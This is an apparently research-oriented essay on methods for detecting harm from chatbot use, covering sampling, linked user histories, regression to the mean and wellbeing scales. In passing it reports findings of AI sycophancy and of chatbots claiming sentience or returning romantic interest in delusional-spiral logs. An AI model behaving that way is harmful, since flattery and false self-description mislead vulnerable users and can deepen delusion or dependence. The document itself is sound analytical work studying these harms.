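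This shows that the behaviours cluster, but not that they build up. If an assistant claimed to have feelings in every reply of one conversation in ten, and never in the others, the lift would be about 10 even though nothing had changed within any conversation. Akpinar and colleagues offer their detections as components for longitudinal monitoring, and the detections could be used that way. But this test covered consecutive replies within a conversation, which may be only minutes apart, and didn't track any user from month to month.

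Akpinar and colleagues do not equate a detection with harm. An affectionate or flattering reply may have no effect on one person and contribute to another's isolation, depending on circumstances that the log doesn't contain. Harm may also emerge only after many conversations, and then it can't be identified from a single reply. They say that separate longitudinal research, with an independent assessment of the users, is needed to find out which patterns predict bad outcomes. They also warn against using the detections to judge individual users.

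The same caution applies when a detector finds none of the eight behaviours. Even a perfect detector would have found none in six months of Ruth's chats.

### Where this evidence is strongest

Researchers can detect rare events in large samples. Actualised action distortion occurred in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, or about 270. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably have contained none. Without the larger sample, researchers might have had anecdotes about people who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, but no estimate of how often this happened.

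The results also arrive quickly. The main sample in *Who's in Charge?* covered about a week, whereas a study of social withdrawal needs months. A company can repeat the same classification after it releases a new model and look for a sudden change. OpenAI measures live conversations partly because doing so can detect shifts in how people use its models. Its tests before release focus instead on difficult cases, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. A sudden rise in these live measurements would be a good reason to investigate before a slower study was finished, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was worse off.

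Conversation-level evidence is probably best used to find and correct faults in the assistant. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance for its next models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject and also improved in other areas.

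OpenAI similarly estimated that a 2025 update cut the rate of ChatGPT responses that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. Such comparisons need no information about users' later lives because they assess only the replies. But they require agreement about what a good reply is, and clinicians who rated responses to sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

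## Why a sample of conversations cannot show whether people got worse

A bigger sample would fix some of these studies' weaknesses, but not the main one, which is that they can't show whether anyone got worse. If Anthropic classified 400 million conversations instead of 4 million, it would know the share of affective conversations almost exactly, but very different sets of personal histories can produce the same share.

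Economists call this an identification problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes identification from statistical inference. Statistical inference deals with the error that comes from a finite sample, while identification concerns what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. If two states of the world would generate identical data, a researcher can't tell them apart by collecting more of the same data. The researcher needs either a different kind of data or an extra assumption, and any doubt about the assumption carries over to the conclusion.

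For a sample of conversations, the problem is easy to write down. Let user i have nᵢ chats, of which a share pᵢ are affective. A conversation-level study estimates

P = Σ nᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

With 1,000 users, this is one equation with 1,000 unknown values of pᵢ. Even if a study measures P again every month, P can stay the same while every pᵢ changes.

### Four worked examples

The users in these examples are invented, but two of the rates are real. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, and Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076%.

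The percentage of chats that are affective doesn't show how those chats are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 chats each, and 2.9% of the 100,000 chats are affective. Each user might have had about three of these 2,900 chats, which would mean that most people occasionally talk to the assistant about their lives. Or 29 users might have had all 2,900 and never talked to it about anything else, in which case someone should probably find out how those 29 people are doing.

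Few users appeared more than once in Anthropic's sample, which averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. A small group could still account for a large share of all such conversations. If a study kept one chat in 400 at random, each of the 29 users would have about a 22% chance of appearing, and those who did would average only 1.13 chats.

The best evidence on whether emotional cues are concentrated among a few users comes from researchers who linked chats to accounts. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers for these cues over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most classifiers, most users triggered them in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their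 conversations. Emotional cues therefore seem fairly concentrated, at least among heavy voice users, but a percentage pooled across all users could not have shown this.

A steady monthly count doesn't show whether the same people are affected each month, and OpenAI's weekly estimate of emotional attachment has the same limitation. Suppose the 29 users exist and the count stays at 29 all year. The total affected over the year could be 29 if they are the same people throughout, or 348 if the group is new every month. A steady count equals the number of new cases a month multiplied by the average number of months a case lasts, so 29 new cases a month that each last a month give the same count as about 2.4 new cases a month that each last a year.

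Social scientists have long known about this problem. *Panel Studies*, an encyclopedia article on surveys that return to the same people, describes a US survey of young men who had left school. The share in work rose from 81.3% in 1963 to 90.6% in 1965. Because the survey covered the same men both times, it also showed that 18.7% of them had changed status, mostly into work but sometimes out of it. The two totals alone would have been consistent with anything from about 9% to 28% changing status.

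The difference matters for deciding what to do. IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* gives the example of poverty. A single measurement can't separate people who are permanently poor from those who move in and out of poverty, although the two groups may need different policies. Similarly, 29 people who have depended on an assistant for a year probably need something different from 348 people who each had a bad month.

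Suppose that every chat raises a user's tone by 0.2 on Anthropic's scale from −1 to +1, while the level at which the user starts falls by 0.05 a week. Every chat counts as an improvement, because subtracting the starting score from the final score cancels out the starting level. Yet after eight weeks the user starts 0.4 lower than at first, and even finishes 0.2 below where the first chat began.

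The average starting level can also stay the same while every user gets worse. It would fall if everyone began to decline in the same week, but people join at different times. Suppose equal numbers of users are at each stage of the decline, from week 0 to week 8, and newcomers replace those who leave. If everyone joins at a level of 0, the average starting level is −0.2 every week.

**Risk per person.** A rate of 0.076% per conversation sounds negligible, but people have many conversations. If every chat carries the same independent risk, the chance that a user has at least one such chat in 500 is

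1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and probably a bad one here. Among 1,000 users with 500 chats each, the rate implies 380 such chats. With independent risks they would involve about 316 people. If each person involved had 20 of them, they would involve only 19 people. The rate itself allows any number from 1 to 380.

Evidence on heavy users suggests that these conversations are concentrated among a few people. Some of the people whose logs appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, in hundreds of conversations, within a few months. So 32% is likely far too high as a share of people, but the few involved may have a great many of these conversations.

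Publishing rates per person as well as per message helps show whether flagged messages come from many people or a few. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. Dividing the first rate by the second and multiplying by the average number of messages per user gives the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. If users averaged 35 messages a week (an invented figure), flagged users would have about five flagged messages each. This average covers only one week, so it cannot show whether those users got worse.

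### Heavy users and people who leave

A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users, because someone with ten times as many conversations is ten times as likely to supply any given one. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories. The median participant had 105.5 conversations, but a minority with very long histories raised the mean to about 244. A quarter of participants had at least 283 conversations and another quarter had 34 or fewer, so in a pooled sample anyone in the top quarter would count at least eight times as much as anyone in the bottom quarter. The donated companion-app histories in *From Reliance to Overreliance* are even more skewed, with a mean of 439 turns per user and a median of 47.

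How much this distorts a result depends on whether heavy users differ from other users in what is being measured. Sehgal and colleagues gave each participant equal weight in their main comparisons so that the heaviest users wouldn't dominate. This would hardly have mattered for one basic measure, the share of conversations about mental health, which was about 3.5% across all conversations and works out at about 3.8% when averaged across participants. Researchers could only discover that the two figures were close because they knew which participant each conversation came from.

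The percentage of conversations that are affective, even when calculated separately for each person, can also be a poor guide to who is worse off, because heavy use can hide a problem. A programmer who has 1,000 chats a month about code and 30 about wanting to die has an affective share of 3%, close to Anthropic's average. Someone who has three chats a month, one of them about an argument with a sister, has a share of 33%.

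Sampling individual messages or replies raises a similar difficulty because it favours long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Sampling replies would therefore pick up more romantic messages than sampling conversations, and switching between the two methods could look like a change in behaviour.

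People who leave cause the opposite distortion. Suppose half of a group of users hold steady at 0 while the other half decline to −0.4 over eight weeks and then quit. The group's average drops to −0.2 by the end of the eight weeks, then returns to 0 the week after the declining users quit, which looks like a recovery even though nobody has recovered.

Surveys that follow people over time also lose some of them. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, warn that systematic attrition, in which certain kinds of people are more likely to drop out, can degrade a sample. But unlike researchers with a fresh sample of conversations, survey staff have a list of the people who dropped out. They can trace these people, offer them more money to return, or at least compare their earlier answers with everyone else's.

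A drop in one person's use is hard to interpret. If Ruth's nightly chats stop in July, she may be seeing her friends again, she may have switched to a competitor's assistant, or she may feel too low to type. The original assistant's logs would look the same in all three cases.

When a user stops sending messages, the logs can make a bad outcome look like a good one. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had relied on one AI companion for more than a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt something like grief and stopped using it. A company that treated heavy use as the problem would have counted that user's departure as a success.

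*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a researcher's three-year study of their own panic attacks, reconstructed from chats, health records and other dated material. The records show ChatGPT use in 31 of the 43 episodes, so a history built only on ChatGPT logs would leave out the other 12, more than a quarter of the total. That proportion comes from one person's experience and means little for anyone else.

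### What linking accounts would fix

Most of the ambiguity in the four examples would go away if researchers linked each person's chats and put them in order. They could count how many people had the affective conversations and check whether the same accounts came back each month. They could also see whether a user's conversations began in a more negative tone over time, give each user equal weight, and at least notice when someone stopped using an account.

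Linking chats from the same user can also correct the labels on individual chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless without the context of the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in serious cases. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the newer approach improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. If earlier chats can change the right reply, they can presumably also change the right label.

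However, linking each user's conversations gives a classifier more chances to wrongly flag that user. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000 would flag at least one chat for 39% of users who have 500 harmless chats each. A study that counts every user with a single flag could therefore report an alarming number of users, almost all of them flagged in error. Counting only users with repeated flags would help, unless the classifier keeps making the same mistake about the same person.

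Even with better classifiers and complete histories, researchers would not be measuring the user's life outside the chat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used linked histories to show that participants brought a steadily wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, and suggests that this may indicate how dependent they become. But people also use a tool for more things as they learn what it is good for. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the new uses replaced, such as whether someone who now asks ChatGPT about a rash used to ask a doctor, a sister or nobody.

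Sehgal and colleagues tested more directly how much a linked history reveals about a person's health. Their participants completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. The researchers then tried to predict from each person's chats whether they had scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591. Given one randomly chosen person above the threshold and one below it, the model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

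Of the people the model flagged, 34% were above the threshold, compared with 25% of all participants. The model also missed about half of the people above the threshold. These were fairly simple models based on word use, and a current language model reading the full histories might do better. But the result is a good reason to ask people how they are, even when a long linked record is available.

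Linking each user's conversations would not show why someone changed, either. Phang and colleagues found a small group of users whose emotional cues increased over time, but they lacked the information to tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else in the users' lives caused the increase.

### How far conversation-level evidence can go

There is still a reasonable case for evidence from single conversations, and parts of it survive these objections.

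The best evidence of decline in a sample of conversations is what users say outright. If someone writes that they can't get through the day without the assistant, that conversation alone suggests that something may be wrong. Users also describe their own past. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as showing severe reliance, for instance, users said that years of therapy had not helped. A user could also write that they used to see friends every week and now see nobody. A single conversation can therefore contain evidence of change over months, and a large enough sample will include people who report having got worse.

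When users say in a chat that they have got worse, their statements resemble answers to a one-off survey that asks people to recall how things used to be. Datta and colleagues warn that present circumstances affect these memories. For example, people on the brink of divorce may recall more strife with their parents than they would have reported at the time. Someone who is miserable in June may similarly misremember how they felt in January. Unlike a survey, which asks everyone the same question, a chat log contains only what people happened to mention. These statements can establish that some users believe they have declined, and can be grounds for helping those users, but they can't show what proportion of users have declined.

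The absence of visible downward spirals is weaker evidence. Anthropic called it "reassuring" that users' language did not generally become more negative during emotional conversations. This counts against the fear that the typical emotional conversation makes people feel worse as it goes on, but an average can't rule out spirals in a small minority. Sharma and colleagues rated 7,200 conversations, about 0.5% of their sample, as having moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and found that this potential escalated during most of them. Escalation in so small a share would barely change the average across all conversations.

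Users may decline slowly from one conversation to the next, and finding no spirals within conversations is not evidence against this. Li and colleagues use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They say assessors should not conclude that a system is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

A company can draw a new sample of conversations every month, which gives what survey researchers call repeated cross-sections. UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* explains that such data can show how a group changes but not how any individual does. In Datta and colleagues' terms, repeated cross-sections measure net change, the difference between two totals, but not gross change, which counts everyone who moved in either direction.

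A large enough rise in the number of dependent users can, however, show that some people got worse, even if the researcher follows nobody over time. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and a reliable test finds 10 of them severely dependent in May and 40 in June. If the users are the same people, at least 30 must have become severely dependent. If 20 users left and 20 joined, all the newcomers might have arrived dependent, but at least 10 of the continuing users must still have got worse.

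The calculation needs counts of people, not conversations, and a limit on how many of them are new. It also cannot interpret a flat trend, which could mean no change or equal numbers of people getting better and worse. Sharma and colleagues found a rising trend in rated Claude conversations, but their data provide neither the counts nor the limit. They did rule out the possibility that users had simply moved towards riskier subjects, because the rate of potential distortion also rose within those subjects.

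## Following the same users through their logs

A company that holds its users' chats can link them by account and follow each person for months. Outside researchers can do the same with histories that users export and donate. Both must choose whom to follow, when to start and how to summarise what they find, and a poor choice can produce a false trend or hide a real one.

### From an account to a trend

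A random sample of accounts represents users fairly but contains few people in trouble. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a study of 10,000 people would include about 15 of them. Researchers therefore often recruit heavy users, or whoever is willing to hand over a history, and neither group is typical. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed a first study and donated their ChatGPT histories. In a follow-up, 425 of those 767 provided histories, about one in seven of the original group.

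The researcher then sets a baseline, ideally from a record that begins with the person's first chat. If Ruth's record began in April, her nightly conversations would already look normal for her.

Next, the researcher uses an account identifier to gather each person's conversations, runs the same classifiers over all of them and keeps the dates. To summarise the result, one can fit a straight line for each user:

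yᵢ(d) = aᵢ + bᵢd + error

Here yᵢ(d) is the share of user i's conversations on day d that a classifier flags, and the slope bᵢ is the average change in that share per day.

The share of a person's chats that are emotional can stay flat while their use rises sharply. If Ruth had two chats a week in February, one of them emotional, and fourteen a week in April, seven of them emotional, her share would be 50% in both months, so counts are worth tracking too. A straight line is also a poor fit for problems that come and go. Sehgal and colleagues instead counted the months in which more than 5% of a person's conversations were about mental health. Among participants with at least six active months, those with moderate or worse symptoms of depression had more such months. But the researchers measured depression only once, so they couldn't tell whether symptoms rose and fell with the chats.

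A study also needs a rule for days without chats and for users who leave. A share of the day's chats can't be calculated when there are none, so that day drops out of the fitted line, whereas a count for that day is zero. In their survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that 108 of the 439 people who answered the follow-up had stopped using chatbots, and coded their later use as zero. That measures their use accurately but doesn't show why they stopped. A log study can at least report leavers separately and check whether their conversations were becoming more negative before they left.

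### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, applied most of this procedure to Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, starting in late 2024 soon after the feature's release, they identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. Anyone who made the list once counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study, which covered about three months. They then kept only the power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000 people. For comparison, they drew a random sample of voice users.

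The classifiers worked in two stages. Five broad classifiers checked each conversation for signs such as loneliness or possible dependence. If one found a sign, the system ran related narrower tests, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people or whether the assistant used a pet name. This saves a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers miss a cue, the narrower tests don't run and the cue goes unrecorded. The system stored only the labels, tied to an internal user identifier, and nobody read the conversations.

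Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often. A small share of the power users accounted for much of the emotional content. But the researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users who ranked highest for pet names may not be the ones who ranked highest for seeking support. The rankings could reflect either one small group that shows many signs or several groups that each show one.

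Phang and colleagues looked for change over time by fitting a line to each user's daily rate of triggering a given classifier. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half. They describe three types of user: those who triggered the classifier less over time, those who never triggered it or barely changed, and those who triggered it more. Most slopes were flat or downward.

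Chance probably explains some of the movement at both ends. If a user had three conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of being flagged, the fitted line would rise or fall by an average of about 12 percentage points from the first day to the last, even though the user hadn't changed. Sorting thousands of such users by slope would therefore put large rises at one end and large falls at the other. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the order of each user's days, refitting the lines and seeing whether the real slopes are more spread out than the shuffled ones.

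Phang and colleagues also offered both groups an 11-question survey in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. They could compare answers with labels for about 400 power users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations flagged for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is decent evidence that the labels reflect something users would recognise in themselves, and it supports using them to measure who is attached. Because the comparison used a single survey, it doesn't show whether the labels can measure who is becoming more attached.

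The 400 were also an unusual sample because they had chosen to answer a pop-up that appeared only on ChatGPT's website. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, and someone who used it every night but never opened the website would not have seen the survey.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that heavy voice use is a good way to find attached users. Power users were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and these were minority views in both groups.

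### Enrolment at a peak

The downward slopes may partly reflect how people entered the study. They joined on a day when they had used ChatGPT unusually heavily, and more ordinary days usually follow, an effect called regression to the mean. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that assessing people only after they had reached heavy use may have biased the results.

Because the rule selected people by number of voice messages, that number would tend to fall after enrolment even if nobody's habits had changed. The share of conversations that were emotional would also fall if people talk most on the days when they are most upset. The study didn't test this directly, but it seems likely, because users who spent more time with ChatGPT also had more emotional cues in their conversations.

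The size of the effect depends heavily on how long the researchers follow each person. Suppose a user triggers a classifier in 10% of conversations on ordinary days and 40% on bad days, and a random tenth of days are bad. If a bad day leads to this user's enrolment, the expected rate is 40% on that day and 13% on every later day. A line fitted to the daily rates falls by about 10 percentage points on average over 14 consecutive days, including the day of enrolment, but by less than 3 over 60 days. A 14-day minimum therefore allows a fairly large false decline.

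Dropping the day of enrolment would remove the problem in this example, but real bad days often come in runs, and a person who joins in the middle of a divorce may take weeks to return to normal. Rolling enrolment may make the problem worse, because people who always talk a lot would mostly have joined the list early. Someone who first joined in the eighth week had failed to qualify on about fifty earlier days, and so was more likely to be having an unusual day or to have only just discovered the feature. Steeper declines among late entrants than among early ones would suggest that the enrolment rule was contributing to the declines.

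Similar doubts apply to studies without a comparison group. *PAIR* (2026) describes a 14-day test of an emotional-support agent with 19 people. Its researchers say they could not separate the effect of the agent's guidance from regression to the mean.

A better design would select users by their use in one month, leave a gap, and then start measuring the trend. It would also fit the same trend lines to randomly chosen users who joined on the same dates. Phang and colleagues had a random group, but they classified only a sample of its conversations and reported slopes only for power users.

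Enrolling users at a peak should push their slopes down, so it can't easily explain why some users' emotional cues increased. Those users are still the most worth following up, once the researchers have ruled out chance.

### Copilot users who barely changed

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through 812,650 conversations between April and September 2024. They sampled users by their number of active days, not for a single busy day, drawing about 250 people for each number from one to 49 and about 250 with 50 or more. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months so that most histories would begin near the person's first conversation.

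They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. People changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. They also used the assistant for fewer kinds of task. Changes across the whole platform were about three times as large as changes within individuals.

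The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across Copilot, but fell among people who were active on 11 to 25 days. The overall average rose because people who joined later had longer conversations from the start. An analyst who saw only that average might have concluded that Copilot was drawing its users into longer conversations.

New users can shift the totals for emotional use in the same way. Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, when rising sign-ups brought in more casual users. The figures don't show whether any existing users had started using Claude more for personal matters.

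Comparing long-standing users with newcomers doesn't separate the effects of use from differences in who stays. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users succeed about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers at the same task, and concludes that skill improves with practice. That may well be right, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that the people who became Copilot's most active users differed from the others even in their early conversations. Some of the gap could therefore exist because people who get poor results leave. Likewise, if long-standing users are more attached to an assistant, their attachment may have grown with time, or people who were already attached may have stayed.

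Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on the public WildChat conversations. Changes within individuals were again usually much smaller than changes in the totals. The individual results are less reliable because the researchers had to treat each scrambled internet address as one person. WildChat's users also resembled Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones.

These findings don't show that dependence is rare or doesn't grow, because the study measured the length, complexity, purpose and subject of conversations, not how attached users were. Its statistical tests also concerned averages, and the researchers acknowledge that individuals may have moved in different directions. If 1% of users went from 5% emotional conversations to 55%, the overall average would rise by only half a percentage point, and it wouldn't rise at all if another 1% moved the opposite way. The individual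 slopes that Phang and colleagues used would be better for finding such people, and the Copilot sample would be a better place to look for them.

Dividing histories by active days also hides how much time passed between those days. Someone who used Copilot on eight days in a fortnight and someone who used it on eight days over five months both get four quarters of two active days each. This may not matter for a task such as summarising documents, but a study of mood needs the actual dates. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about conversations separated by uneven gaps, during which a person's circumstances and goals may change.

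### People who describe delusional spirals

Researchers can also start with people who say they have been harmed and work back through their chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some answered a public call for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

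The researchers developed 28 labels and had a language model apply them to every message. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. Journalists had independently confirmed the events described in some participants' chats, so there is little doubt that spirals of this kind occur.

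This sample can't be used to estimate how often delusions occur. The participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, or joined through an organisation for such people. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so all 19 logs contain delusions.

The selection also rules out most conclusions about risk factors. Every participant received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. Such messages may contribute to delusions, or nearly everyone who talks to chatbots for that long may receive them. To find out, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm.

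Although these logs are long, the study provides fairly little evidence about change over months, because its main analyses cover only the next few messages or the rest of a conversation. The logs were also often incomplete, and the researchers had no diagnoses or clinical outcomes. With fuller records, they might date the first sign of a delusion and see what the user and the chatbot had said in the weeks before it, but they would still be studying only people who got worse, with no comparison group.

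### Errors in a linked record

An account only approximates a person, because someone may use ChatGPT at work, Claude at home and a companion app at night, and each company would see only part of that use. Even a single company's data can mislead if a study covers only one feature. Phang and colleagues classified only voice conversations, so a user who switched from speaking about their troubles to typing about them would have appeared to improve.

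Shared accounts cause the opposite error. If Ruth's teenage son started using her account to talk about a break-up, her log would suddenly show romantic distress. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses from the WildChat data because they looked like shared networks. These addresses had produced about 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. For Copilot, they had account logins and browser cookies, which identify users more reliably, though people still clear cookies and change devices.

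Deleted chats are a particular problem for donated histories, since people are presumably most likely to delete the ones that embarrass or upset them. Deletion can also create a false trend. A user who has ten emotional conversations every month, but has deleted half of the older ones, will seem to have doubled their emotional use. A company that labels conversations as they happen may avoid this, if it is allowed to keep the labels after the user deletes the conversations.

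Updates to the assistant are harder to deal with because they affect everyone's logs at once. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the study of 300 donated histories, shows how they can mislead. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from about 40% to nearly 70% in roughly the year after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Over a similar period, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to be glad or sorry, rose from about 30% to 60%. Users' tendency to address it as if it were human stayed between 20% and 30%.

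The rise in companionship probably reflects both people growing more attached and ChatGPT changing its manner, but the companionship figure exaggerates the change in users. It counts anyone with at least one companion-like exchange in the month, so it can rise just because people chat more. The average share of each person's exchanges that were companion-like rose much less, from 5.7% to 9.1%. The label matched human judgement only 72% of the time, and the language model that assigned it had read the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's increasingly human-like replies. Labelling users' messages separately from the assistant's would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, although people also adapt what they write to the replies they get.

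The choice of participants may also affect the results. Everyone in the sample had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT briefly and gave up.

Classifiers' error rates can also drift. A constant error rate distorts the level of a trend more than its direction, but error rates change when a company replaces the model behind a classifier. Suppose 10% of a user's conversations are emotional throughout the year, and the classifier catches 60% of them until June and 80% afterwards. Ignoring false alarms, the measured share would go from 6% to 8%, an apparent rise of a third. An unchanged classifier can also produce a false trend if users' slang changes, or if people write more briefly about a problem they have already explained.

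False alarms build up within a long conversation, just as they do over a long linked history. For conversations with at least K messages, Phang and colleagues propose an adjustment that asks how likely a random selection of K messages would be to include a flagged one:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

N is the number of messages tested, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set at 10, a 50-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.2 instead of 1. Without this adjustment, a user could seem to be growing more emotional just because their chats got longer. When the researchers applied it to data from their separate randomised trial, the overall pattern stayed similar, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower.

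The simplest remedy for drift is to relabel the entire history with one fixed classifier, but this requires the conversation text. Studies that keep only labels to protect users can't do this. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), for example, uses 140,834 messages from 52 people, covering December 2022 to August 2026, but retains only labels and timestamps. If the researchers later found a fault in a label, they would have to ask everyone to donate their conversations again. A compromise is to keep a fixed set of old conversations from people who consent, and test each new classifier on them to measure how much it has changed.

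People also need to check labels that are rare and serious. In the delusional spirals study, two researchers read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. When a user has only two or three such flags, errors on this scale could determine whether their record shows a rising trend.

### What a perfect log leaves open

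Suppose a researcher had every message Ruth ever sent to any assistant, all correctly labeled. The log would show her conversations becoming more frequent and more personal between February and April. It would look the same whether the assistant had gradually replaced her friends, her closest friend had moved abroad, or she had become depressed and lost interest in going out. She might not mention the friend's move, and people often don't know why they have started doing something more.

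The order of events in a log doesn't establish that one caused another. If the assistant's replies became warmer in March and Ruth began to write every night in April, a loss in February could explain both changes. It could have made her messages sadder, which drew warmer replies, and also left her with empty evenings to fill.

The log also doesn't show what the conversations replaced. Even with full histories, Sehgal and colleagues could not tell whether users turned to ChatGPT instead of other people or in addition to them.

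A trend that changes direction on the day of a model update is better evidence, because nothing in Ruth's life caused the update. If thousands of users' conversations become more emotional that week, the new model is a plausible cause. But an update in early December would coincide with the approach of Christmas, and if every user received it on the same day, nobody would be left on the old model for comparison.

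## Measuring what happens outside the chat

What researchers learn about Ruth's life away from the assistant can depend a good deal on how they ask.

### Choosing an outcome and a scale

The outcome should be something that would change if the suspected harm had occurred. For social withdrawal, that is contact with other people rather than loneliness, because people can feel lonely in company or happy alone. The question must also cover a period that fits the gap between surveys. In a monthly survey, a question about the past two weeks works, but one about the past four months would cover mostly the same period each time.

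Most studies of chatbot users rely on short questionnaires. The randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran alongside their study of voice users measured loneliness with the ULS-8, social contact with the LSNS-6, emotional dependence with the ADS-9 and problematic use with the PCUS. Doctors and researchers commonly screen for depression with the PHQ-9 and for anxiety with the GAD-7.

| Scale | What it covers | Scoring | What a score means |
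|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (ULS-8) | How often the person feels left out, isolated or short of companionship | Eight items, total 8–32 | Higher is lonelier; no agreed cut-off |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | How many relatives and friends the person is in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help | Six items, total 0–30 | Below 12 suggests a risk of isolation |
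| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | Emotional dependence, reworded to refer to a chatbot | Nine items, averaged from 1 to 5 | Higher is more dependent; no cut-off for chatbots |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Signs of compulsive use and of harm to the rest of life | Items averaged from 1 to 5 | Higher is more problematic; not a diagnosis |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Nine symptoms of depression over two weeks | Total 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
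| Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | Seven symptoms of anxiety over two weeks | Total 0–21 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |

Cut-off scores need careful interpretation. A PHQ-9 score of 10 is a reason for a proper assessment, which might find depression, a recent bereavement or a thyroid problem. The LSNS-6 threshold comes from research on older adults and may not suit students. The PCUS has no such threshold, so researchers can compare groups' averages but can't tell from an average of 2.1 whether a group is unwell. The PHQ-9 also includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so anyone using it needs a plan for responding to the answers. The PHQ-8, which Sehgal and colleagues used, leaves that question out.

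A change in one person's score may be mostly noise. If a scale has standard deviation s and reliability r (the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error), the smallest change that chance alone would rarely produce is about

1.96 × √2 × s × √(1 − r)

With a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, both invented but plausible for a depression scale, one person's score would have to change by about 5.5 points before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. If Ruth's PHQ-9 score rose from 8 to 11, she would cross the cut-off for moderate symptoms, but the rise could easily be chance. Group averages can reveal much smaller changes because random errors largely cancel out across many people.

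An established scale can also miss the change a study is meant to detect. The LSNS-6 counts how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month. Ruth went from three evenings a week with friends to one a fortnight, but if she still heard from each of them monthly, her answer would be the same in June as in January. The scale is good for identifying people who have hardly anybody, but a study also needs a question about how often people see their friends if it is to detect that someone has begun to see less of them.

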